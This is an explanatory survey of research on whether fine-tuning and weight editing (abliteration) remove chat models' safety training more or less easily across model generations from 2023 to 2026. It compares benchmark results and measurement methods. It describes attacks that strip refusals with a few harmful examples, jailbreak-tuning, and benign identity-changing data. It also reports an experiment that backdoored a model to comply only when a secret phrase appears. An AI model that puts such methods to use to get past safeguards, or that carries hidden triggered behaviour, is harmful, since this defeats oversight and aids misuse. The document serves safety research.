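# Whether safety training became harder to remove by fine-tuning across model generations

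## Safety training, fine-tuning and how resistance to removal is measured

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Developers do this late, after the model has learned most of what it knows. Since 2023, researchers have shown that further training on a few harmful examples can be enough to remove safety training. It is still an open question whether the safety training of models from 2024 to 2026 is harder to remove than that of the 2023 models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases directly and found that the answer differed between model families. The question is hard to settle partly because researchers measure difficulty of removal in several ways, which can rank the same two models differently.

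### How a chat model is made

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user types in and has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing them. In instruction training, the developer then trains it on sample conversations in which an assistant does what a user asks. Safety training teaches the model to refuse some requests. The developer may train on written refusals, or may collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train the model towards the preferred one, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often mix instruction training and safety training, and few publish the details, so the boundary between the two is blurry.

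Models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, and that knowledge is hard to remove. Safety training comes later and mostly leaves it in place. Young cites work in which preference training left a model's capacity to produce toxic text intact but taught the model to bypass it. To remove safety training, an attacker therefore only has to change how the model responds to requests, without teaching it chemistry or hacking.

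### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. In the simplest version each example pairs a request x with a target answer y of T tokens, and the training program computes the loss

−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The loss is small when the model already gives the target answer a high probability. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and one such shift, usually computed on a batch of examples, is a step. The procedure is the same for customer-service transcripts as for answers to questions about explosives. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of compliance with harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, though it can weaken refusals as well.

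Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. These trained numbers are new, although Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* both describe LoRA as adjusting a subset of the model's parameters. In this example, BA can change W along at most eight directions, but such limits make little difference to an attacker. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models both ways and got average harmfulness scores of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82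 with full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Weight editing, often called abliteration, doesn't require any harmful answers. The person editing the model compares its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then changes selected weight matrices to suppress refusal. According to Young, a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor are enough.

### Who can fine-tune what

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A developer can ship content filters with open weights, but users can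 easily switch them off, leaving only the safeguards in the weights themselves.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and the provider trains its closed model without handing over the weights. The provider can screen the data and test the result. It also chooses which models customers can tune, which limits what outsiders can learn about newer generations. Microsoft lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as generally available for tuning, but GPT-5 only in private preview. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026. Existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 retire on January 14, along with their fine-tuned versions. Google still lets customers tune a recent model. Google Cloud's *Tune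 Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its sample job, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* dates that model's release to May 19, 2026.

Only the developer can fine-tune the remaining closed models, so outside researchers cannot test how easily fine-tuning removes those models' safety training. For recent generations, they depend heavily on open-weight models.

### The measures of difficulty

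The most intuitive measure is how many examples, how many training steps or how much money an attacker needs to remove the refusals. In the literature that Casper and colleagues reviewed, dozens of steps undid ordinary safety training. Researchers who build special defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while independent testers found that the best of these defences withstand several hundred steps. None of these units shows directly how hard an attack is in practice, since even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

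Many experiments instead fix the fine-tuning budget and score the resulting model's answers to harmful requests. A judge model rates how fully and usefully the answers comply. One common score is StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024). It runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, so vague answers score low.

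Testing only after a fixed amount of fine-tuning makes a model that just delays the damage look more resistant than it is. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured harmfulness at 21 checkpoints along each run and called the result a cost curve. The idea comes from older work on adversarial attacks, which recommends doubling the attacker's iterations to check whether success still rises. In all 72 of the paper's runs on models with added defences, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release.

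A worst-case measure reports the most harmful result from many attack attempts. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do. But the most harmful of 40 results will tend to be worse than the most harmful of five, so worst-case scores are comparable only when they come from the same number of attempts.

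Two further measures count refusals. Residual refusal is the share of harmful requests that a model still refuses after an attempt to remove its safety training. Young measured it on 972 requests. The surviving share, which Young calls conditional refusal retention, is the same measure calculated only on the requests that the model refused before the attempt.

Counts like these mean little if the edit has badly damaged the model. Young guarded against that with a cap on KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's probability distribution over the next token is from the original's. If P is the original distribution and Q the edited one, the divergence is Σ P log(P/Q), summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two agree and grows as Q gives low probability to tokens that P made likely. For a model with only two possible opening tokens, at 90% and 10%, an edit that moves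 them to 80% and 20% produces a divergence of about 0.04 (in natural logarithms), and a move to 70% and 30% produces about 0.12. Young's cap was 0.1, measured on the first token of the answer and averaged over 100 harmless prompts. This divergence is easy to compute but is not a very good proxy for damage, because Young found that staying under the cap did not limit the loss of capability.

### A worked example

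In an invented example, an older model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 6 after. A newer model refuses 95 before and 19 after. Every request that a model still refuses after fine-tuning is one it also refused before.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Harder to strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual refusal | 6% | 19% | Newer |
| Share of original refusals that survive | 10% | 20% | Newer |
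| Percentage points of refusal lost | 54 | 76 | Older |
| Log-odds of refusal lost | 3.16 | 4.39 | Older |

After fine-tuning, the newer model's refusal rate is 13 points higher than the older model's, and it kept twice the share of its original refusals, yet it lost far more refusals. The log-odds in the last row are the logarithm of the ratio of refused to answered requests, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Young reports changes in both points and log-odds because the same effect can have opposite directions on the two scales. If the newer model had ended at 43 refusals, it would have lost fewer points than the older one (52 against 54) but more log-odds (3.23 against 3.16).

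Points lost is probably the weakest guide of the four. The older model had only 60 points to lose, so it could never have lost 76, and the measure makes a model look worse for having refused more requests before fine-tuning. The surviving share comes closest to measuring whether safety training became harder to remove. Residual refusal matters more to anyone worried about misuse, and both models do poorly on it. After fine-tuning, the older one answers 94 of the 100 requests and the newer one answers 81.

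Two attacks on the same model can produce different results if they use different random seeds, so a single run per model cannot show how much of the result is due to chance rather than resistance. Young repeated ten of the edits with a second seed to estimate this variation.

### What else can look like a generational difference

Real models also differ in how safe they are before tampering. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.64 before any tampering, so much of its worst-case score of 0.90 afterwards was due to weak initial safety.

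Consecutive releases also differ in size and architecture. One of Young's pairs compares Qwen2.5-7B with the newer but smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The Gemma and OLMo models in the same comparison rescale each component's output before adding it to the signal running through the network, which makes some edits incomplete for reasons unrelated to safety training.

Fine-tuning attacks have improved along with the models. A published figure for a 2023 model usually reflects the attacks of its time, so comparing it with the result of a 2026 attack on a 2026 model reflects differences between the attacks as much as between the models. Running the same attack on both models avoids this problem, but settings that suit the old model may suit the new one badly, and a poorly tuned attack can make a model look more resistant than it is. Searching for good settings separately for each model, as in TamperBench,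 seems the best remedy available, though it takes a lot of compute.

Results also depend on how refusals are counted. Some researchers search for stock phrases and others use a trained judge model, and the choice can change the result considerably. Young cites a comparison with human labels in which phrase matching scored 0.37, the WildGuard judge that Young used scored 0.61, and judges fine-tuned for the task scored about 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in StrongREJECT under tampering correlated only moderately, at 0.54 to 0.71, with increases on three other safety benchmarks. A trend line that joins an early paper's phrase counts to a later paper's judge scores is therefore close to worthless. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem across the whole field,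 where differences in scope, assumptions about the attacker and metrics make results hard to compare.

Counting refusals can also overstate an attack's success when the attack makes the model less capable. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks, prompts written to get past safety training, tend to reduce a model's capabilities, and fine-tuning can do the same. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on capability loss and maximised only harmfulness, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may agree to every request but give answers too poor to be of much use to the attacker, and a refusal count would still record a complete success. Zloczower and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model keeps its general capability.

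### Three senses of "deep"

Researchers often call safety training shallow or deep, but they don't always mean the same thing. Some mean how far into an answer the training changes the model's predictions. In this sense, safety training is shallow if it mainly changes predictions for the first few tokens, where a refusal begins, and has little effect on later ones.

Others use "depth" to mean how widely safety training is spread inside the network. Young reviews two experiments that bear on this. In the first, removing a single direction from the internal activity of 13 chat models suppressed refusal. The second located the weights critical for safety in about 3% of the parameters. Refusal that depended on many directions and many layers would be deeper in this sense.

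"Deep" can also mean durable, so that the safety behaviour survives further training or editing. The usual term for this is tamper resistance.

Safety training that is deep in one sense may not be deep in another. Refusals that extend far into an answer might still disappear after a few hundred more training steps. A model that keeps refusing after an edit does not necessarily have widely spread refusal, since later layers sometimes compensate for a component that the editor has removed. Young also cites a 7-billion-parameter model in which safety training against simulated attacks moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more directions. Measurements inside a model can suggest why its safety training lasts or fails, but measuring how durable that training is requires trying to remove it.

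## The first fine-tuning experiments on chat models, 2023 and 2024

In October and November 2023, four research groups reported that they had removed the safety training of leading chat models with small datasets and at most a few hundred dollars. Their targets included Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These results are the usual baseline for claims that safety training is harder or easier to remove from later models.

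Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse unsafe requests in three steps, according to *Llama 2* (2023), the paper released with the models. It first trained the models on adversarial prompts paired with safe answers. In the RLHF stage, it then added a reward model that scores answers for safety. Finally, it collected the safer answers the models gave when told to be safe and responsible, and trained them to answer that way without being told. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the safety data behind Llama 2-Chat at about 100,000 examples and undid its effect by fine-tuning on 100.

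### From ten examples to a hundred

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other requests, 30 from each of 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. To check GPT-4's ratings, four of the researchers also rated 400 answers. When answers were classed only as harmful or harmless, the chance-corrected agreement between the researchers and GPT-4 was 0.79 out of 1.

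Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The rate was 87.0% with fifty examples and 91.8% with a hundred, so nearly all the increase came from the first ten. Llama-2-7b-Chat was slightly more resistant, going from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, 80.3% with fifty and 80.0% with a hundred. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates for Llama.

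The fine-tuned models were still capable enough to be useful to an attacker. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, before training on 100 harmful examples and 7.46 afterward. The largest Llama 2 chat model scored 6.86.

Yang and colleagues tried a similar attack on eight open-weight models from five organisations, using 100 question-and-answer pairs and less than an hour on a graphics processor. Before fine-tuning, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0% (both Llama 2 models) and 25.5% (Falcon-7B-Instruct) of 200 test questions. Afterwards, all eight did so for 98.0% to 99.5%, and the Llama 2 models were no safer than Falcon-7B-Instruct. With only 50 training examples, Llama-2-13B-Chat still gave forbidden answers 93.0% of the time. Fine-tuning barely changed the model's average score on six general benchmarks, which went from 55.8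 to 55.1.

### Larger models

Safety training was not obviously harder to remove from larger models. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) applied LoRA to all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, then had a person read the fine-tuned model's answers and add any refusals the search had missed. The model scored 62% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, before fine-tuning and 63% after.

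The work used one graphics processor and cost less than $200, including the generation of training data. Lermen and colleagues withheld the dataset and the exact method to make the attack harder to copy, so the number of training examples is unknown. They also found that the original Llama 2-Chat models did not refuse as reliably as the 95% figure suggests. A simple jailbreak prompt cut their refusal rate to between 35% and 55% on a separate set of 520 harmful instructions.

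In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples, with answers written by a weaker, uncensored model. On 59 test prompts, GPT-4 gave useful harmful answers to 4 before fine-tuning and 56 afterwards. GPT-4 was the most capable model of the time, and the researchers noted that one might expect such a model to be less susceptible to losing its protections. Fine-tuning on about 30 examples was nearly as effective, although more of the resulting answers also discouraged the user from going ahead.

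Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245, more than half of it for writing prompts. They estimated the fine-tuning cost at about $63 by extrapolating from the price for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had no public price for tuning GPT-4.

They concluded that the expectation about powerful models was wrong, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 but published only its general benchmark scores, not its rate of harmful answers. The paper therefore shows that GPT-4's safety training could be removed, but not whether this was easier or harder than for GPT-3.5.

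The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered. It doesn't use refusal rates throughout because Qi and colleagues' middle ratings cover answers that are neither clear refusals nor full compliance.

| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Reported cost | Answered before | Answered after | How the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% | GPT-4 judge, top rating only, 330 requests |
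| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | Not reported | 0.3% | 80.0% | Same |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | Under 1 GPU-hour | 0.0% | 98.5% | Filtering rules and manual check, 200 questions |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | Under 1 GPU-hour | 0.0% | 99.5% | Same |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not published | Under $200 | 5% | 99.4% | Anything not counted as a refusal, 783 questions |
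| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% | Human rating, 59 prompts |

### Training data with no harmful content

Qi and colleagues also weakened refusals with data that contained nothing harmful. They wrote ten conversations in which the assistant takes on a new, unconditionally obedient identity and carries out innocuous requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both had a harmfulness rate of 0% before fine-tuning on these conversations. Afterward, depending on how long the training ran, the rate was as high as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

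Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data did less damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. On Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. On Dolly, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama's from 0.6% to 12.1%. The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. Longer training on Alpaca brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate back down to 23.0%, probably because overfitting also made the model worse at producing harmful answers. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with refusing. Later researchers have studied benign fine-tuning much more closely.

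The same group tested mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data as a remedy. Adding 100 refusal examples to the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. The group also used mixed data to train the model to comply with harmful requests only if they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was then 4.2% on requests without the phrase and 63.3% on requests with it, so a low harmfulness rate after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the safety training has survived.

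### Why a few examples go so far

Yang and colleagues' attack carried over to the three categories in their test questions (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), although none of them appeared in the training data. The 100 training examples were too few to teach a model much about crime or to cover every kind of it. Training Llama-2-13B-Chat only in English raised its violation rate from 19.5% to 98.5% on questions in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. Training on single exchanges also carried over to longer conversations, where 28 of 30 still produced unsafe answers at the second turn. Spreading the 100 examples over ten categories of forbidden question instead of two raised an automatic harmfulness score by only about a tenth.

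The researchers gave broadly the same explanation. In their view, safety training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so fine-tuning only has to change its general tendency to refuse, and that change extends to topics not covered by the examples. Qi and colleagues inferred from their results that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Zhan and colleagues wrote of a general "affirmativeness" that fine-tuning can easily alter. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) cites a related proposal by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" around a largely unchanged model. On that account, even harmless data can replace a safety-focused wrapper with a neutral one.

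Yang and colleagues also cite LIMA, an earlier result in which about 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions. That result makes it less surprising that a hundred examples can change which requests a chat model accepts.

The identity-changing data is the best evidence for this explanation. Those ten conversations contained no harmful information, so anything the models then produced about fraud or weapons must have come from their earlier training. But the experiments tested only behaviour, so they can't show what changed inside the network or why it changed so easily. A more specific account, in which safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, came later.

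The effect of fine-tuning also did not fully generalise to prompts unlike the training data. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder prompts outside their training data, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 refused 6 of them when asked directly. It answered those 6 only after a few preparatory turns of conversation, which did not work on the original model. Lermen and colleagues added 103 questions about copyright, which their training data did not cover. Their overall figures imply that the fine-tuned model refused about 12 of these, compared with 5 of the 783 questions on topics it was trained on. They still counted this as generalisation, which seems fair, but the transfer was less complete than it appears from the headline numbers.

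### Why the early results do not form a trend

These experiments are strong evidence that safety training could be removed from the models of 2023 with few resources. The finding held for open and closed models, for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and for four groups working with different data, so overturning it would require a large error in every paper.

Comparing percentages between papers is much less reliable than comparing them within one paper. Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both fine-tuned all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues reported harmful answers to 80.0% of test questions, and Yang and colleagues reported 98.5%. Because the model was the same, the 18.5-point gap must come from differences in the data, the training, the test questions or the way harmful answers were counted. A similar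 gap between a 2023 model and a 2025 model tested in different papers would therefore not by itself show that the newer model was more resistant.

Even before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's measured safety varied between papers. It answered 1.8% of harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' test and 6.8% in Zhan and colleagues'. Pelrine and colleagues used a judge modelled on Qi and colleagues' and got 63.7%, largely because they added text to each request that nudged the model towards complying. On the judge's five-point scale, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's average harmfulness score from 1.13 to 4.75 in Qi and colleagues' test and from 4.33 to 4.84 in Pelrine and colleagues'. The scores after fine-tuning are similar, but the apparent loss of safety is about seven times as large in Qi and colleagues' paper.

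The measured share of harmful answers depends on the scoring method, even when the answers are identical. For the Alpaca-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues measured 44.5% by searching for refusal phrases and 31.8% with their GPT-4 judge. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in measured safety after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning.

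Comparisons within a single paper avoid some of these problems, but the early ones have their own. Yang and colleagues' eight models scored within 1.5 points of each other, or three questions out of 200, because the attack was strong enough to push them all close to the maximum. A weaker attack might have shown larger differences. Which of Qi and colleagues' two models lost more of its safety depended on the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost far more than Llama with ten harmful examples (88.8% against 50.0%), but far less with ten identity-changing examples and the shortest training (7.3% against 54.2%). OpenAI also controlled most of the training settings for its own model, so the two models were never trained in quite the same way.

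Removing safety training cost less for Llama 3, Meta's next generation, than for Llama 2 because attackers had better tools, so the drop does not show that the newer models were less resistant. *Badllama 3* (2024) put the cost at under $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with a ceiling of $200 for Llama 2-Chat 70B a year earlier. These figures are not directly comparable, since the $2.50 covers only computing time, while Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget also covered generating the data. *Badllama 3* attributes the saving to better fine-tuning algorithms, which cut the work from tens of GPU-hours in 2023 to minutes in 2024. The same algorithms would presumably have lowered the cost for Llama 2 as well.

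*Safe LoRA* (2024), a paper about a defence, briefly reports a contrary result. With the same harmful dataset, removing Llama 3's safety training took more aggressive fine-tuning than removing Llama 2's, even though Llama 3 was less safe before the fine-tuning.

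## The same fine-tuning applied to many open-weight models

Three later studies each applied a single fine-tuning procedure to between 15 and 24 open-weight models, which avoids most of the differences in method that make the 2023 results hard to compare. In two of them, every model became more willing to answer harmful requests, and the 2025 models ended up about as harmful as the 2024 models. In the third, larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones, except in one series.

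### Nine attacks on 21 models

For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models. Sixteen had no added defences: eight from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, six from Meta's Llama 3 and two versions of Mistral-7B. These 16 have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

Six of the nine attacks are forms of harmful fine-tuning. Three of these six are full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training on the same harmful examples translated into French. The other three are kinds of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker adds a jailbreak prompt to every training example so that the model learns to comply when it sees that prompt. Two more attacks fine-tune the model on extracts from books, with no harmful examples. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the numerical form of the prompt until the model complies.

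Each fine-tuning attack in the main experiment used 1,350 examples, while Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used 100 in 2023. The 40-trial search, which limited the loss in MMLU-Pro score to 10%, varied training length and other settings.

Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and average scores across malicious attacks ranged from 0.82 to 0.85. One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its mean score of 0.84 was only slightly above those for the simpler methods, full fine-tuning and LoRA. Training in French was less effective, at 0.76, but still made the models answer harmful requests in English.

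The attack on the prompt had comparatively little effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. But each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run, so the researchers used one fixed group of settings instead of searching for the best ones. A search might have made the attack look stronger.

Release date doesn't explain the differences that remain. Hossain and colleagues give no dates, but Mistral-7B first appeared in 2023, Llama 3 in 2024 and Qwen3's technical report in May 2025. The worst-case score was 0.90 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.88 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at least 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. Three models from three developers can't establish a trend, but a large improvement between 2023 and 2025 should have been visible, and there is no sign of one.

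The search could have missed a smaller improvement. Such a thorough search is a good test of whether an attacker can succeed, but it reveals little about how much work the attack takes. Because the search also chose the length of training, a model that needed several times as much training as another could still get the same score. Yang and colleagues' 2023 experiment had a similar weakness.

Fine-tuning on book extracts did much less damage than harmful fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after the two benign attacks and 0.85 after the malicious ones. Even 0.35 is probably higher than a developer would cause by accident, because the search kept the most harmful of 40 results here too, while a developer adapting a model for ordinary work would choose the settings that improve performance on the task.

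### How much safety training is left

The 16 undefended models are eight base models and the eight chat models made from them. Comparing each pair gives a rough estimate of how much safety training remains after an attack. If a chat model and its base model are equally harmful after the same attack, the attack has probably removed nearly everything that safety training added.

Hossain and colleagues scored the answers with two versions of StrongREJECT. The main results come from GPT-4o mini following a written rubric. The second version uses a small model trained to reproduce the rubric's scores. Its average scores after malicious attacks were as follows.

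| Model | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3-1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

The Qwen3 chat models were less harmful than their base models at every size, while the Llama 3 chat models were more harmful at every size. The main results follow the same pattern. With the rubric, for example, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84, although their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89.

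The refusal rates make it doubtful that Qwen3, the newer series, shows progress between 2024 and 2025. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B refused 15% of harmful requests on average and its base model refused 9%. At 8 billion parameters the difference nearly disappeared, with 11% for the 2025 chat model and 10% for its base model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 2024, also refused 10%.

Qwen3-8B's small advantage over its base model came mostly from harmful answers that were slightly vaguer and less convincing. That makes the model a little less useful to an attacker, but safety training may not be the cause. The researchers read ten answers from the unmodified Qwen3-4B and found five refusals and five incoherent replies. Some of the answers after tampering may therefore be poor because the model handled the test format badly.

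The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and its base model refused equally often after the attacks, but the chat model gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. This was because instruction training had made the Llama chat models better at answering questions, and they kept that skill when they lost their refusals. The base models often continued the user's text instead of replying to it, even after fine-tuning.

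The scoring method affects the results here more than model generation does. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the rubric and 0.76 with the trained scoring model. That difference of 0.09 is three times the range of average rubric scores among the undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. StrongREJECT scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers used different scoring methods.

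### Fifteen models from 2024 to 2026

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested a wider range of recent models with a different attack. In *GRP-Obliteration*, they fine-tuned 15 models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters each. Their method uses reinforcement learning and needs no written answers to harmful requests. They ran it once with a single request from a relatively mild category of harm, and once with a larger set of harmful requests.

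The table below orders the models by the date of the developer's technical report, which can be a few months after the release. Sorry-Bench is a set of 450 harmful requests, and its score is the percentage that the model fulfilled. The StrongREJECT scores come from that benchmark's trained scoring model.

| Technical report | Model | Sorry-Bench before | After one request | After larger set | StrongREJECT before | After one request | After larger set |
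|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 97.5% | 96.4% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| August 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 83.9% | 98.2% | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| December 2024 | Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 91.6% | 95.0% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| December 2024 | Qwen2.5 14B | 31.1% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 8B | 69.8% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
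| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 77.7% | 95.9% | 91.6% | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 56.8% | 96.6% | 93.2% | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 12B | 37.3% | 76.4% | 90.0% | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| May 2025 | Qwen3 8B | 50.7% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| May 2025 | Qwen3 14B | 47.0% | 96.8% | 85.9% | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 13.2% | 93.0% | 91.4% | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
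| January 2026 | Ministral 3 8B Instruct | 30.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| January 2026 | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 50.5% | 88.2% | 88.6% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| January 2026 | Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 30.2% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| January 2026 | Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 75.9% | 90.9% | 97.3% | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was among the safest models before fine-tuning. Training on one request raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 13.2% to 93.0%. After that training, it fulfilled at least 60% of the requests in every category, including those unrelated to the training request. Its StrongREJECT score of 0.46 was the lowest of the 15 models trained this way. Since it still answered most harmful requests, the low score may reflect less useful answers more than remaining refusals.

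Newer models were no safer after fine-tuning. After training on one request, the four models with reports from 2024 had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.60, and the eleven later ones averaged 0.59. After training on the larger set, the 2024 models averaged 0.60 and the later ones 0.65. The DeepSeek models are hard to date because they are older Llama and Qwen models retrained on another model's answers, but leaving them out changes the later averages only slightly, to 0.58 and 0.66. The Sorry-Bench averages for the 2024 and later models were similarly close, at 90% and 92% after one request and 94% and 93% after the larger set.

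The individual results also follow no order by date, and either generation can look better depending on which column is chosen. After fine-tuning on the larger set, Gemma 2, from 2024, had the lowest StrongREJECT score, and Ministral 3 8B Instruct, one of the newest models, had the highest. After fine-tuning on one request, Llama 3.1, from 2024, had the highest score, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, had the lowest.

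The models usually kept most of their general ability after fine-tuning, but not always. Training on one request lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 8B's score on a test of instruction-following from 58.6% to 25.0%, and Qwen3 14B's score on school mathematics from 92.1% to 70.6%. Russinovich and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of general ability that it kept. This combined measure averaged 81% after training on the larger set and 79% after training on one request.

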